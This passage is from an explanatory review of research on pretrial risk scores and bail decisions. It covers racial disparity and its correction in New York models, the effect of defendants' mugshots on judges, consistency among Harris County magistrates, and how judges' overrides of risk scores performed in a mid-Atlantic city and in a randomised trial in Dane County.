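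They then ranked white, Black and Hispanic defendants separately, and stopped jailing Black and Hispanic defendants once each group reached the number the judges had jailed. This preserved almost all of the reduction in missed court dates. Even when they capped each minority group's share of the jail population at its share of all defendants, the ranking did better than the judges. A court could therefore use the scores to reduce both racial disparity and missed court dates, but only if it explicitly considered race when applying them.

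The make-up of the jail population is a fairly coarse measure, however, because it can stay much the same while two people with equal misconduct potential face different chances of release. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) applied their own measure to a similar model. They trained gradient-boosted trees on data from released defendants, left out race, ethnicity and gender, and set the cut-off so that the model recommended release for 73% of defendants, the city's actual rate.

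Among people with equal misconduct potential, the model recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants, nearly twice the judges' gap of 4.2 points. A simpler regression model produced a gap of 6.7 points. In *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), the Center for Court Innovation reported a related problem with a test tool it ran on New York data. The tool was about equally accurate for each group overall, but it more often misclassified Black defendants as high-risk.

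These results show that a model can be unfair even when its inputs don't include the defendant's race. They don't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who predicted only missed court dates and measured a different kind of disparity.

### How the inputs cause the problem, and a correction

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, explain where the disparity comes from. They consider scores that are a weighted sum of inputs, as most risk scores used before trial are. For each input k, let β be its weight in the score, and let Γ be the average difference in that input between Black and white defendants with equal misconduct potential. The disparity in the scores is then

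Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γₖβₖ.

Suppose, hypothetically, that police and prosecutors treated Black defendants more harshly in the past, so that they have on average half a conviction more than white defendants who would behave the same way. If each conviction adds four points to the score, this input alone raises Black defendants' scores by two points. In New York, nearly all the inputs raised Black defendants' relative scores. A conventional model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 points, or 8%, higher than those of white defendants with equal misconduct potential.

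The correction is to subtract each input's Γ from every Black defendant's value for that input and then refit the model. In the example, this would subtract half a conviction from every Black defendant's count. Every Γ is then zero, so Δ is zero whatever the weights are. Estimating Γ requires information about people whom judges jailed, so Arnold and colleagues again extrapolate from the more lenient judges.

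The corrected model removed the disparity and reduced the average squared error of its predictions by 12.1%. The researchers call this a "free lunch". Accuracy improved because the corrected model accounts for selective labels, which the conventional model ignores, so removing disparities in other settings could still reduce accuracy.

The law may be a bigger obstacle. Under the correction, two defendants with identical records can receive different scores because one is Black and the other white, which may count as unlawful treatment based on race. A conventional score may also be open to legal challenge because of its unequal effects. Arnold and colleagues say the law is unclear here, and acknowledge that a model that is fair by their definition will generally be unfair by at least one other.

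### Arrest as a measure of offending

A new arrest depends on the police as well as the defendant. If officers are more likely to arrest a Black defendant than a white one who has committed the same offence, arrest records will overstate the risk that Black defendants pose.

In an audit of judges, this error makes discrimination look smaller than it is, because part of the unequal treatment is mistaken for a response to risk. Arnold and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only missed court dates as the outcome, which are less prone to the error. The gap between defendants with equal potential was 5.1 points, slightly larger than before, so their finding does not depend on arrest data.

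The consequences are more serious for a predictive model, because if it is trained to predict arrests, its predictions will reflect policing as well as offending. The correction described above can remove distortions in past arrests and convictions used as inputs, but not a distortion in the outcome, since it equalises scores among people with the same potential for *recorded* misconduct.

### Judges and release recommendations since 2021

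New York's current risk tool, the Release Assessment, avoids part of this difficulty by predicting only whether a defendant will attend court. It turns seven facts about the defendant into a score from 0 to 25. The judge, prosecution and defence then receive one of three recommendations: release without conditions, consider all options, or do not release without conditions.

*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025), a study from the research group Data Collaborative for Justice, compared the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without conditions for 87% of Black, 88% of Hispanic and 85% of white defendants. Judges agreed with that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanour cases but only 30% of violent felony cases. The violent felony cases also showed a clear racial pattern.

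| Violent felony cases, 2021–2023 | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release without conditions | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| Judge grants it, when recommended | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Judge sets bail or orders jail, when the tool recommends release | 44% | 39% | 29% |

Most of the remaining defendants went free under supervision. Adjusting for charge, criminal history and other factors reduced the Black–white gap in unconditional release from 17 percentage points to 9, and the gap in bail or jail from 15 to 6. Unadjusted figures for 2024 still show a gap. Davis Vanguard's *Racial Disparities Persist in New York’s Bail System Despite Reform Efforts* (2026) quotes the Data Collaborative as finding that 49% of Black and Hispanic people in the city's violent felony cases faced bail or jail, compared with 38% of white people.

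Goh and colleagues conclude that judges give too much weight to criminal history and unstable housing, which the score already takes into account. They are probably right that this widens the racial gap, but it is harder to say whether the extra weight is a mistake. Defendants with these problems score lower even within the group recommended for release, so a judge who only wanted a higher chance of attendance would also release fewer of them. On the other hand, among people charged with violent felonies who were recommended for release and whom judges released, 92% attended every court date, though that figure leaves out everyone the judges jailed.

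The study also cannot compare people with equal misconduct potential. As in the cocaine example, the unadjusted gap may include real differences in risk, while the adjusted gap may hide discrimination that works through criminal history or housing. Goh and colleagues could not tell whether judges had looked at the recommendation, so some departures may be deliberate overrides and others may come from judges who never consulted the tool.

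### What a mugshot reveals about the judge

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Ludwig and Mullainathan studied another thing judges can see, the defendant's face. Using data on arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, they trained a deep-learning model, a type of neural network that can work directly with images, to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant. A version given only the mugshot accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions, depending on how accuracy was measured.

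The word "predictable" matters here because judges' decisions are hard to predict from any data. Given one defendant whom a judge jailed and one whom a judge released, the mugshot model picks out the jailed one 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the least favourable predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the most favourable. The difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

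The model predicts what judges do, and Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim that a face can reveal how a defendant will behave. They tentatively attribute the influence of the face to judicial error. Adjusting for age, gender, race, skin colour and traits that psychologists had already studied, such as how trustworthy a face looks, barely reduced the model's predictive power, so race was not the main explanation for that influence.

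To find out what the model was responding to, the researchers used a second system to alter mugshots, since two real faces would differ in too many irrelevant ways. The system changed a face just enough to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail, producing pairs of artificial faces that were otherwise as similar as possible. Online participants saw these pairs, guessed which face had the higher predicted chance of jail, and learned whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from just above chance to nearly 70%. The researchers then asked them to describe the difference in words.

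Many participants said that the faces with a lower predicted chance of jail looked better groomed. The researchers asked outsiders to name the difference because they might have read their own ideas into the pictures. A separate group of participants then rated mugshots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with both the model's predictions and judges' real decisions. Repeating the procedure with grooming held constant produced a second feature, which participants described as a wider, rounder or heavier face.

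Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, or 24% of the average jailing rate. They jailed the quarter with the heaviest faces 7 points less often than the quarter with the least heavy faces, or about 30% of the average rate. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not been aware of either pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues had suspected that New York judges overreact to a defendant's appearance, and grooming and heavy faces are two specific features they may be overreacting to. If judges consistently favour well-groomed defendants, though, that is a bias and not just noise.

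A correlation with grooming could still reflect something else, such as poverty, drug use or mental illness. Ludwig and Mullainathan found no sign that these explained the results, and they ran an experiment. Participants played the judge, deciding whether to release defendants based on a criminal record and a mugshot. The researchers had randomly altered the mugshots to make the faces look more or less groomed, or more or less heavy. Participants were stricter with defendants who had worse records, and also with those whose faces looked less groomed or less heavy. Since the alterations were random, the faces must have caused the difference in the experiment. But the participants weren't judges and the decisions were hypothetical, so the effect on real bail decisions remains a hypothesis, which is how Ludwig and Mullainathan present it.

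## Consistency among magistrates in Harris County, Texas

The New York audits compared judges' decisions with what defendants did next. An auditor can instead look for noise by checking whether similar defendants get similar decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for Harris County, which includes Houston. The researchers built separate models for 21 magistrates, tested how well simple rules could reproduce each magistrate's decisions, and estimated how often the magistrates would agree.

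### Who still gets a hearing

Until 2019, a written schedule set misdemeanour bail in Harris County. Bail started at $500 and rose in $500 steps with the charge and the criminal record. Most people who came before a magistrate could not pay. A lawsuit settlement changed the system, and most people arrested for misdemeanours now go free soon after booking.

Six categories of defendant still go to a hearing, including people accused of domestic violence and people arrested while awaiting trial on another charge. The magistrate hears from the prosecutor and a public defender, then chooses between a personal bond, which is a promise to return, and a secured bond, which requires money up front. To impose a secured bond in a misdemeanour case, the magistrate must find clear and convincing evidence that the person might flee or endanger the public.

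Manchanda and colleagues started with 531,921 cases from January 2020 to January 2025 and ended with 22,361 hearings. The magistrate refused a personal bond in 82.5% of these hearings. During the filtering, the researchers removed cases in which court staff had recommended release and the magistrate had approved it on paper, which cut the file from 64,803 cases to 30,159. Those were probably the easier cases, so the study measures consistency among the more contested ones.

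### Small trees and the Rashomon set

The models are decision trees, like those in the New York study, but each magistrate gets a single small tree instead of a sum of many. A sparse decision tree is one that the researcher deliberately keeps small, so that a person can read it as a short list of rules. The software gives each tree a score, and lower is better:

score = share of decisions the tree gets wrong + λ × number of leaves

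A leaf is an end point of the tree, where the tree predicts a decision. Manchanda and colleagues set λ at 0.005, so an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects at least 0.5% of decisions, weighted so that granted and refused bonds count equally.

Many different trees can have nearly the same score. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains all the nearly best trees, here those scoring within 1% of the best. Suppose the best tree gets 20% of decisions wrong and has eight leaves, for a score of 0.24. A tree with seven leaves that gets 20.7% wrong scores 0.242, which is under the limit of 0.2424, so it is in the set.

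Finding the whole set is hard because there are so many possible trees. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) report in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* that only ten yes-or-no facts and up to four questions in a row allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees. Their program, TreeFARMS, builds trees piece by piece, and if a half-built tree would exceed the limit even with no further errors, it discards every tree that could grow from it.

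The sets for the Harris County magistrates ranged from 7 trees to 1,188. For magistrate 17, one good tree uses the defendant's age, while another ignores age and uses a medical condition. An auditor whose software returned only one of these trees might report that age was central to this magistrate's decisions, or that it played no part. The full set shows that the data cannot determine whether age mattered.

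The set also gives the magistrate some protection, because a single tree will get some decisions wrong that an equally good tree would get right. Manchanda and colleagues therefore called a decision unexplainable only if every tree in the magistrate's set got it wrong. A wider set can only reduce the number of such decisions. With the same penalty per leaf but a tolerance of 15%, Xin and colleagues found about 10¹² trees for a well-known dataset on reoffending.

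### How well the trees fit

Across the 21 magistrates, the best tree reproduced between 61% and 99% of decisions, with a median of 78%. The researchers then removed the unexplainable decisions, about 18% of the total, and fitted new trees with at most five questions in a row. These trees reproduced 75% to 100% of the remaining decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of the magistrates. The table shows four magistrates for whom the study gives detailed results.

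| Magistrate | Best tree, all decisions | New tree, after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 84% |
| 2 | 70% | 77% |
| 4 | 66% | 92% |
| 16 | 83% | 92% |

The second set of figures is inflated because the researchers had removed the decisions that good trees get wrong. If a tree is right about 78 decisions out of 100 and wrong about all 18 unexplainable ones, removing those 18 raises its accuracy to 78 out of 82, or 95%, without any change to the tree. The researchers also used a lower penalty for extra leaves in the new trees. The first set is a better measure of how closely a magistrate follows simple rules, but it is also somewhat inflated because the researchers tested those trees on the same decisions they had fitted them to.

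Predicting a refusal every time would be right in 82.5% of hearings, so Manchanda and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for granted and refused bonds. This strategy would score 50% on that measure. The new trees scored 93% for magistrate 4 and 75% for magistrate 2, so their predictions reflected real patterns, but the patterns were much clearer for some magistrates than for others.

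Age was among the 15 most important facts for all 21 magistrates, the number of previous warrants for 19, and whether the defendant was African American for 12. Importance here measures how much a model relies on a fact to predict decisions. It does not show whether the fact helped or hurt the defendant, or whether the magistrate was responding to something correlated with it. The result for race is therefore a reason to investigate discrimination, but it does not establish that discrimination occurred.

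### The decisions no good tree could explain

Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions were unexplainable. Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing forms for 100 of these decisions and in every case found an explanation other than the lapse or prejudice an auditor might suspect.

Some apparent inconsistencies were errors in the data. On one form, somebody had ticked the boxes for both a personal bond and a secured bond. The database recorded a personal bond, but the magistrate had argued against one in the comments.

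Other defendants had charges or custody outside the county that the database did not include. One had missed court, apparently because he was in custody elsewhere. The magistrate knew this and granted a personal bond.

The rest depended on details of the alleged offence. The magistrate granted a personal bond to a man accused of slamming a car door on a woman's ankle, but refused one to a man accused of repeatedly punching his wife and hitting their three-month-old child. Both men faced the same class of charge, and the database recorded both cases only as family assault.

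A departure from the model therefore does not prove human error. Manchanda and colleagues call these cases noise, by which they mean noise in the data. The details of an assault are private information, in the sense used for the New York judges, and a magistrate who ignored them would decide worse. The Harris County study has no evidence comparable to the simulated outcomes in New York, which suggested that judges' departures from a model did harm on balance.

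The check does not clear the magistrates either. It covered about 2.5% of the unexplainable decisions. More importantly, a magistrate who has to justify a secured bond will usually write down some detail that the database lacks, and that detail may not have been the reason for the decision. A stronger test would have been to also read forms from well-predicted hearings and see whether such details were less common there. Even when a detail was the real reason, another magistrate might not have given it the same weight.

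### Similar cases before different magistrates

To compare magistrates directly, the researchers drew groups of three hearings, each made up of a starting case, a similar case decided by the same magistrate, and a similar case decided by a different one. They measured similarity from the recorded facts, giving extra weight to the offence and the defendant's age, and drew about 1,000 groups for each pair of magistrates. Similar cases received the same decision about 76% of the time when one magistrate decided both, compared with about 55% when two different magistrates decided them.

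Two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of defendants without considering the facts would still agree about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). Manchanda and colleagues describe 55% as close to random guessing, but a coin toss is the wrong comparison when one outcome is much more common.

Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, give limits on agreement that make the problem clearer. In simplified form, if one magistrate grants a share p of cases and another grants a share q, then

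|p + q − 1| ≤ share of cases on which they agree ≤ 1 − |p − q|.

Two magistrates who each grant bonds in half the cases could agree on anywhere from 0% to 100% of them. If both grant 17.5%, the county's overall rate, they must agree on at least 65%. Average agreement of 55% is therefore impossible if every magistrate granted bonds at the overall rate in the cases compared. The average may be this low because some magistrates grant far more bonds than others and those who heard few cases count as much as the busiest, or because the sampling over-represented granted bonds.

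The gap between 76% and 55% is better evidence than either figure alone because both come from the same groups of cases. But part of the gap may reflect differences in how strict the magistrates are overall. A magistrate who refused 95% of defendants would match their own earlier decisions about 90% of the time, even without reading the files. Such differences in strictness are still a real inconsistency if the magistrates see similar defendants.

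But the magistrates saw somewhat different mixes of people. A model given only the facts of a case could identify the magistrate 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% for guessing, and the shares of poor defendants and of people subject to immigration holds differed between magistrates. This makes the comparison less reliable than one based on quasi-random assignment. The 76% also does not mean that magistrates contradict themselves in 24% of cases, because two family assaults that look alike in the database can be very different in court.

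Magistrates 4 and 9 are predicted to disagree in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger, compared with about 56% of the hearings overall, so they seem to differ especially sharply over young defendants. No defendant came before both magistrates for the same decision, so the researchers took one magistrate's hearings, used the votes of each magistrate's set of trees to predict the decision, and searched for facts that distinguished the cases where the predictions differed.

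Even so, 94% is probably too high as an estimate of how often the two magistrates themselves would disagree. The best tree for magistrate 4 reproduced only 66% of that magistrate's decisions before unexplainable cases were removed. The search also covered every pair of magistrates and kept up to 50 rules of each length, and the most extreme result from so many is usually due in part to chance. The rule is useful for choosing which hearings to review, but giving both magistrates the same files would be a firmer test of how often they disagree.

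### Virtual judges in other courts

The idea of using models to stand in for judges who never hear the same case comes from Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Equality before the Law*, who call the models "virtual judges". They divided Chinese criminal cases into K groups, for example by region, and trained one model per group to predict the length of the sentence. Every model then sentenced the same n test cases. Their measure, the Legal Inconsistency Coefficient or LInCo, is the average spread of the predictions:

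LInCo = (1/n) × Σ SD(F₁(c), …, F_K(c))

Here F₁(c) is the first model's standardized prediction for case c, SD is the standard deviation across the K models, and the sum runs over all test cases. If the virtual judges always agreed, the score would be zero.

Imperfect models will disagree somewhat even if the real judges are perfectly consistent. When Wang and colleagues created artificial data with no inconsistency between groups, the score was still above zero. They also randomly split cases from a single region into seven groups to give a baseline for comparing seven regions.

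| Offence | Seven regions | One region, split at random |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0.376 | 0.262 |
| Fraud | 0.457 | 0.371 |
| Traffic offence | 0.553 | 0.127 |
| Picking quarrels and provoking trouble | 0.698 | 0.145 |

For theft, random splitting alone produces a score about 70% as high as the regional one, compared with only 23% for traffic offences, so the evidence of regional inconsistency is much stronger for traffic offences. A similar check in Harris County would train separate models on random halves of one magistrate's hearings to show how much of the predicted disagreement comes from the models.

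Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, applied the method to 13 French appeal judges who rule on where children live after their parents separate. For all 13, one type of model predicted a judge's rulings better when trained on that judge's own rulings than when trained on a large pool of other judges' rulings. With two other types, this was true for nine. Most of the 13 sat in a single city, so the models may have learned local differences as well as personal ones. French law makes it a crime to use judges' names to compare their professional practices, and Zambrano had to replace the names with code words before linking them to rulings.

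Evidence from US asylum courts is mixed. In *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, Raman, Vera and Manna (2022) compared decisions on applicants of the same nationality in the same court and five-year period. They concluded that the political climate and the individual judge together explained most of the variation. Their data did not include the merits of each claim, so cases they treated as similar could differ in what mattered most. Auerbach and Sobel argue that earlier research on these courts confused differences in grant rates with disagreement and did not properly account for judges hearing different kinds of cases. They found limited disparity between judges and substantial potential agreement for applications filed between 2007 and 2014. Their result cannot be generalized to bail in Texas, but it shows that estimates of inconsistency can depend heavily on the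 method.

### Agreement without outcomes

If two magistrates decide the same 100 cases and disagree on 20, they have made at least 20 mistakes between them, provided each case has one right answer. But they could agree on all 100 and both be wrong every time. As Auerbach and Sobel point out, comparing officials with their peers will miss discrimination that they all practise in the same way.

The Harris County study did not use data on whether defendants returned to court or committed new offences, so it cannot show whether magistrate 4 or magistrate 9 treats young defendants more sensibly, or whether either approach is sensible. Manchanda and colleagues suggest that comparing magistrates' implicit rules could help with training and common guidelines, and that good data on reoffending would allow auditors to test those rules. Without that test, training could make magistrates more alike by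 spreading the worse rule.

The county's old bail schedule was consistent in this sense. Magistrates followed its amounts in the vast majority of cases, in hearings that typically lasted a minute or two. People with the same charge and record therefore usually got the same bail, and those who could not pay it stayed in jail.

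## Judges who overrule a risk score in two courts

The New York simulations compare judges with a model they never saw. Many American courts already give judges a risk score and leave them the final say, so researchers can study what happens when judges override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that most judges in one large city did worse than the score would have done alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the score alone did worse than the judge. Both papers were published in journals in 2025 with the same main findings, the first in the *Review of Economic Studies* and the second in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

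### A city where every judge sees a score

Angelova and colleagues studied a city they describe only as large and mid-Atlantic. Between October 2016 and March 2020, its judges received a report on each defendant before deciding on release. The report gave two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. Both came from a simple points system based on age, criminal history and the current charges. The report recommended detention for defendants with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of the total, and release for everyone else, in most cases with regular check-ins.

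The report also contained facts not used in the score, such as a detailed description of the charge, the defendant's address and telephone number, and any warning from the officer who prepared it. Judges generally decided from this report, before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The researchers could therefore read most of the information that judges had beyond the score.

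Judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of the 37,855 cases. They released 54% of the people recommended for detention and detained 12% of those recommended for release. The release rate still fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the exact score where the recommendation switched from release to detention, so judges were paying attention to it.

### Comparing a judge with the score at the same release rate

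As in New York, a judge's overrides may reflect a higher or lower bar for jail, and not just a different ranking of risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with a hypothetical rule that releases the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores:

Δ = M(judge) − M(score)

M(judge) is the share of the judge's released defendants who missed court or were rearrested before their case ended. The study calls either outcome misconduct. M(score) is what that share would have been under the rule. If Δ is above zero, the judge's departures from the score make decisions less accurate.

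Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. The rule would release the 80 people with the lowest scores, but the judge jailed some of them, so their outcomes are missing. The researchers need only the average misconduct rate among all defendants in the lowest-scoring 80%. They estimate it much as Arnold and colleagues did for each racial group in New York, by extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%. If the estimate is 12%, this judge's overrides raised the misconduct rate by three percentage points.

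Holding the release rate constant also avoids an argument about which error is worse. A swap that jails a released defendant who would misbehave and releases a jailed one who would behave leaves the number of releases unchanged and corrects one mistake of each kind.

The method depends heavily on the extrapolation. If the researchers had instead assumed the best and then the worst about everyone in jail, the share of judges who do worse than the score could have ranged from 0% to 98%. As a check, they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and tried every possibility for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the score, close to the 90% in the main analysis.

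### Nine judges in ten

At the judges' existing release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the score, a difference equal to 15% of the average misconduct rate. An estimated 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than a rule that released people at random.

The startling comparison with random release follows from the study's totals. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If judges had released everybody, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. Both figures can be right only if the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct less often than those released, at a rate of around 9%.

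That 9% is very rough, because any error in the 14.7% falls entirely on the small group in jail. The share of judges who did no better than chance is also uncertain, with a margin of error from about 42% to 97%. The evidence that most judges did worse than the score is much stronger.

Money bail may partly explain these poor results. The study counts people who couldn't pay bail as detained, so some apparent mistakes in predicting misconduct may actually be mistakes in judging what a defendant could pay. Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges did especially badly when they set money bail.

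Judges might also have had other goals. The law allows the city's judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they could care more about violence than about missed court dates. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the score. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the score among people with equal misconduct potential, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so concern for racial fairness doesn't explain why the rest performed poorly.

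The score that outperformed these judges was simple, and a gradient-boosted model like the one in the New York study lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 percentage points.

### What the better judges do differently

Judges' performance was fairly stable over time, which suggests skill rather than luck. The correlation between a judge's performance in the first and second halves of the period was 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise.

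Angelova and colleagues had too little data to grade individual judges reliably, so they split the judges into two groups. They called judges low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the score, and high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group can therefore include judges who probably do somewhat worse than the score. Its misconduct rate was still 1.5 percentage points below the score's on average, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

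The two groups overrode the score about equally often, and in similar cases. They also gave similar weight to the facts the score uses. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than someone else with the same score.

To see what else the judges were responding to, the researchers trained a model of each group, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York, to predict the group's release decisions from the facts the score uses. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the score. But the low-skill judges did worse than the model of their group, while the high-skill judges did better than theirs. In New York, judges did harm on balance when they departed from their model's predictions. The results from this city suggest that such an average can hide a minority of judges whose departures help.

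The reports offer some clues about what the better judges noticed. Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact helps much to predict misconduct. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult or people about whom the reporting officer had noted a specific concern, both of which do predict misconduct. But adding these details to the copies only slightly changed how well the copies performed, so most of the difference between the two groups of judges remains unexplained.

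The groups also set different conditions of release. Among defendants with the same score, low-skill judges were 9.9 percentage points more likely to set money bail. High-skill judges were 12.8 points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. Angelova and colleagues treat this as a difference in how judges use private information about defendants' needs. It also makes "skill" harder to interpret, because if treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will have better results without being better at forecasting.

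The clearest example of noise is how judges reacted after hearing the occasional case of a person accused of committing murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released that person, and the case revealed almost nothing about the next defendant. Yet judges' release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over their next four shifts before returning to normal. The fall was 10.0 points for non-white defendants and a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. Misconduct among those released didn't detectably decrease.

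Low-skill judges accounted for the reaction. Their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while those of high-skill judges barely changed. The difference between the groups is only borderline statistically significant, so this evidence is only suggestive.

In a survey, 28 of the judges rated the factors they consider when setting money bail. High-skill judges reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Experience, gender, race, party, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor did not predict skill. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. This was the only significant result among eight characteristics, and it was barely significant, so it is weak grounds for choosing judges by their past careers.

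### The trial in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment is a risk score used in more than 40 American counties. It uses nine facts about the defendant's age, charge and criminal record, and leaves out race and gender. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime on separate scales from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no warning for violent crime. A local formula then turns these into a recommendation. In Dane County, the main choice was between a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return, and cash bail.

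From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court received the assessment in a randomly chosen half of eligible first hearings. Court commissioners hold these hearings, but Ben-Michael and colleagues call them judges. Their analysis uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases in the trial.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge sets cash bail | 25% | 26% |
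| Score recommends cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge and score agree | 70% | 76% |

The score was harsher than the judge, and seeing it moved the judge's decisions only slightly towards it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues consider two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits misconduct. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The number of false positives is unknown because of selective labels, but the randomisation lets them measure how the score changes that number.

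In an invented example with 100 cases in each group, the judge without the score gives signature bonds to 75 people, of whom 60 behave well and 15 don't. With the score, the judge also gives out 75 signature bonds, but 62 people behave well and 13 don't. Cases were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If two more of them got one, two fewer must have received cash bail needlessly. The score therefore prevented two false negatives and two false positives.

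Besides randomisation, this reasoning assumes that the score affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision, and that seeing a score in one case doesn't affect decisions in the next. The second assumption is more doubtful, because the same judge decided cases with and without the score. If the judge applied lessons from scored cases to unscored ones, the score would look less useful than it was.

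The actual trial found no significant change in either error for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. But the score had changed few decisions, and with about 945 cases in each group, an improvement of a point or two would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

The complete data also show no benefit. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers the whole trial after a two-year follow-up. The score did influence decisions. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond in the group with the score, compared with 58% in the group without it. But 28% of all defendants in the group with the score committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. The groups also didn't differ significantly in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

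Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may have separated risky from safe defendants poorly, since the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. Bail may also have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, so even a perfect forecast would have prevented little misconduct.

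Bail's weak effect can explain why outcomes didn't improve, but not why the judge's accuracy didn't. Ben-Michael and colleagues measure accuracy only by whether the judge set bail for the people who would have misbehaved without it. A judge who chose exactly those people would be perfectly accurate by this measure, even if bail had no effect on any of them. Accuracy must have failed to improve because of the risk score, the judge's limited use of it, or the size of the sample.

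Before these results were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that from 3 January 2020 the county's court would receive the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody.

### The score and a language model without the judge

No one in the trial had their bail set by the score alone, but the data still put bounds on how well it could have done. When the judge and the score agree, both are right or both are wrong. When the judge gave a signature bond and the score recommended cash bail, the defendant's conduct shows which was right. The right decision is unknown only when the judge set cash bail and the score recommended a signature bond, which happened in 9% of cases where the judge didn't see the score and 7% where the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues considered every possibility for these cases,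 so their result is a range.

Throughout that range, the score alone produced more false positives than the judge. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant. To combine the two errors, the researchers used

total loss = false negatives + ℓ × false positives,

where ℓ is the harm of one needless cash bail relative to one wrongly granted signature bond. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better than the score if ℓ was at least 1.63. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better from 0.35 upwards. Below those values, the data could not settle the question, and the score was not clearly better at any value between 0.01 and 100.

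The result for violent crime reflects the score's cut-off more than the accuracy of its forecasts. Only about 5% of defendants went on to a new violent offence. Judged by violence alone, a rule that sets cash bail for 36% of people must therefore set it needlessly for about 31%, even if it ranks them perfectly. The judge set cash bail for 25%, so the judge's error rate could have been as low as 20%. If both kinds of error count equally, giving everyone a signature bond would have been wrong only about 5% of the time, less often than either the rule or the judge. Violent crime alone is also a harsh standard for a recommendation that takes account of missed court dates and non-violent crime as well.

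The researchers then gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, an open-weight language model Meta released in 2024, and prompted it to decide as a Dane County judge. Llama 3 also made more errors overall than the real judge, including many more false positives. This result is a poor guide to what language models can do in late 2026. More importantly, the prompt told the model to set cash bail if the risks were "too high" but did not define "too high" or state how often local defendants misbehave, and without that information Llama 3 applied a stricter standard than the court's.

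Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which a judge should see or follow the score. For new crime, these were only the cases with fairly high scores and a warning for violence. Showing the score only in those cases would have reduced errors by about one percentage point. In Rambachan's New York simulations, a rule for defendants at the extremes of risk similarly did better than a rule for everyone.

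### Why the two courts give different answers

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 37,855 cases, 62 judges | 1,891 cases, no separate results for each judge |
| Judge with the score, compared with judge without it | Not measured | No significant difference |
| Judge, compared with the score alone | Most judges worse, at the same release rate | Score worse, at its own harsher cut-off |
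| Decision | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Quality of the score | Close to a machine-learning model | Weak at separating risk |

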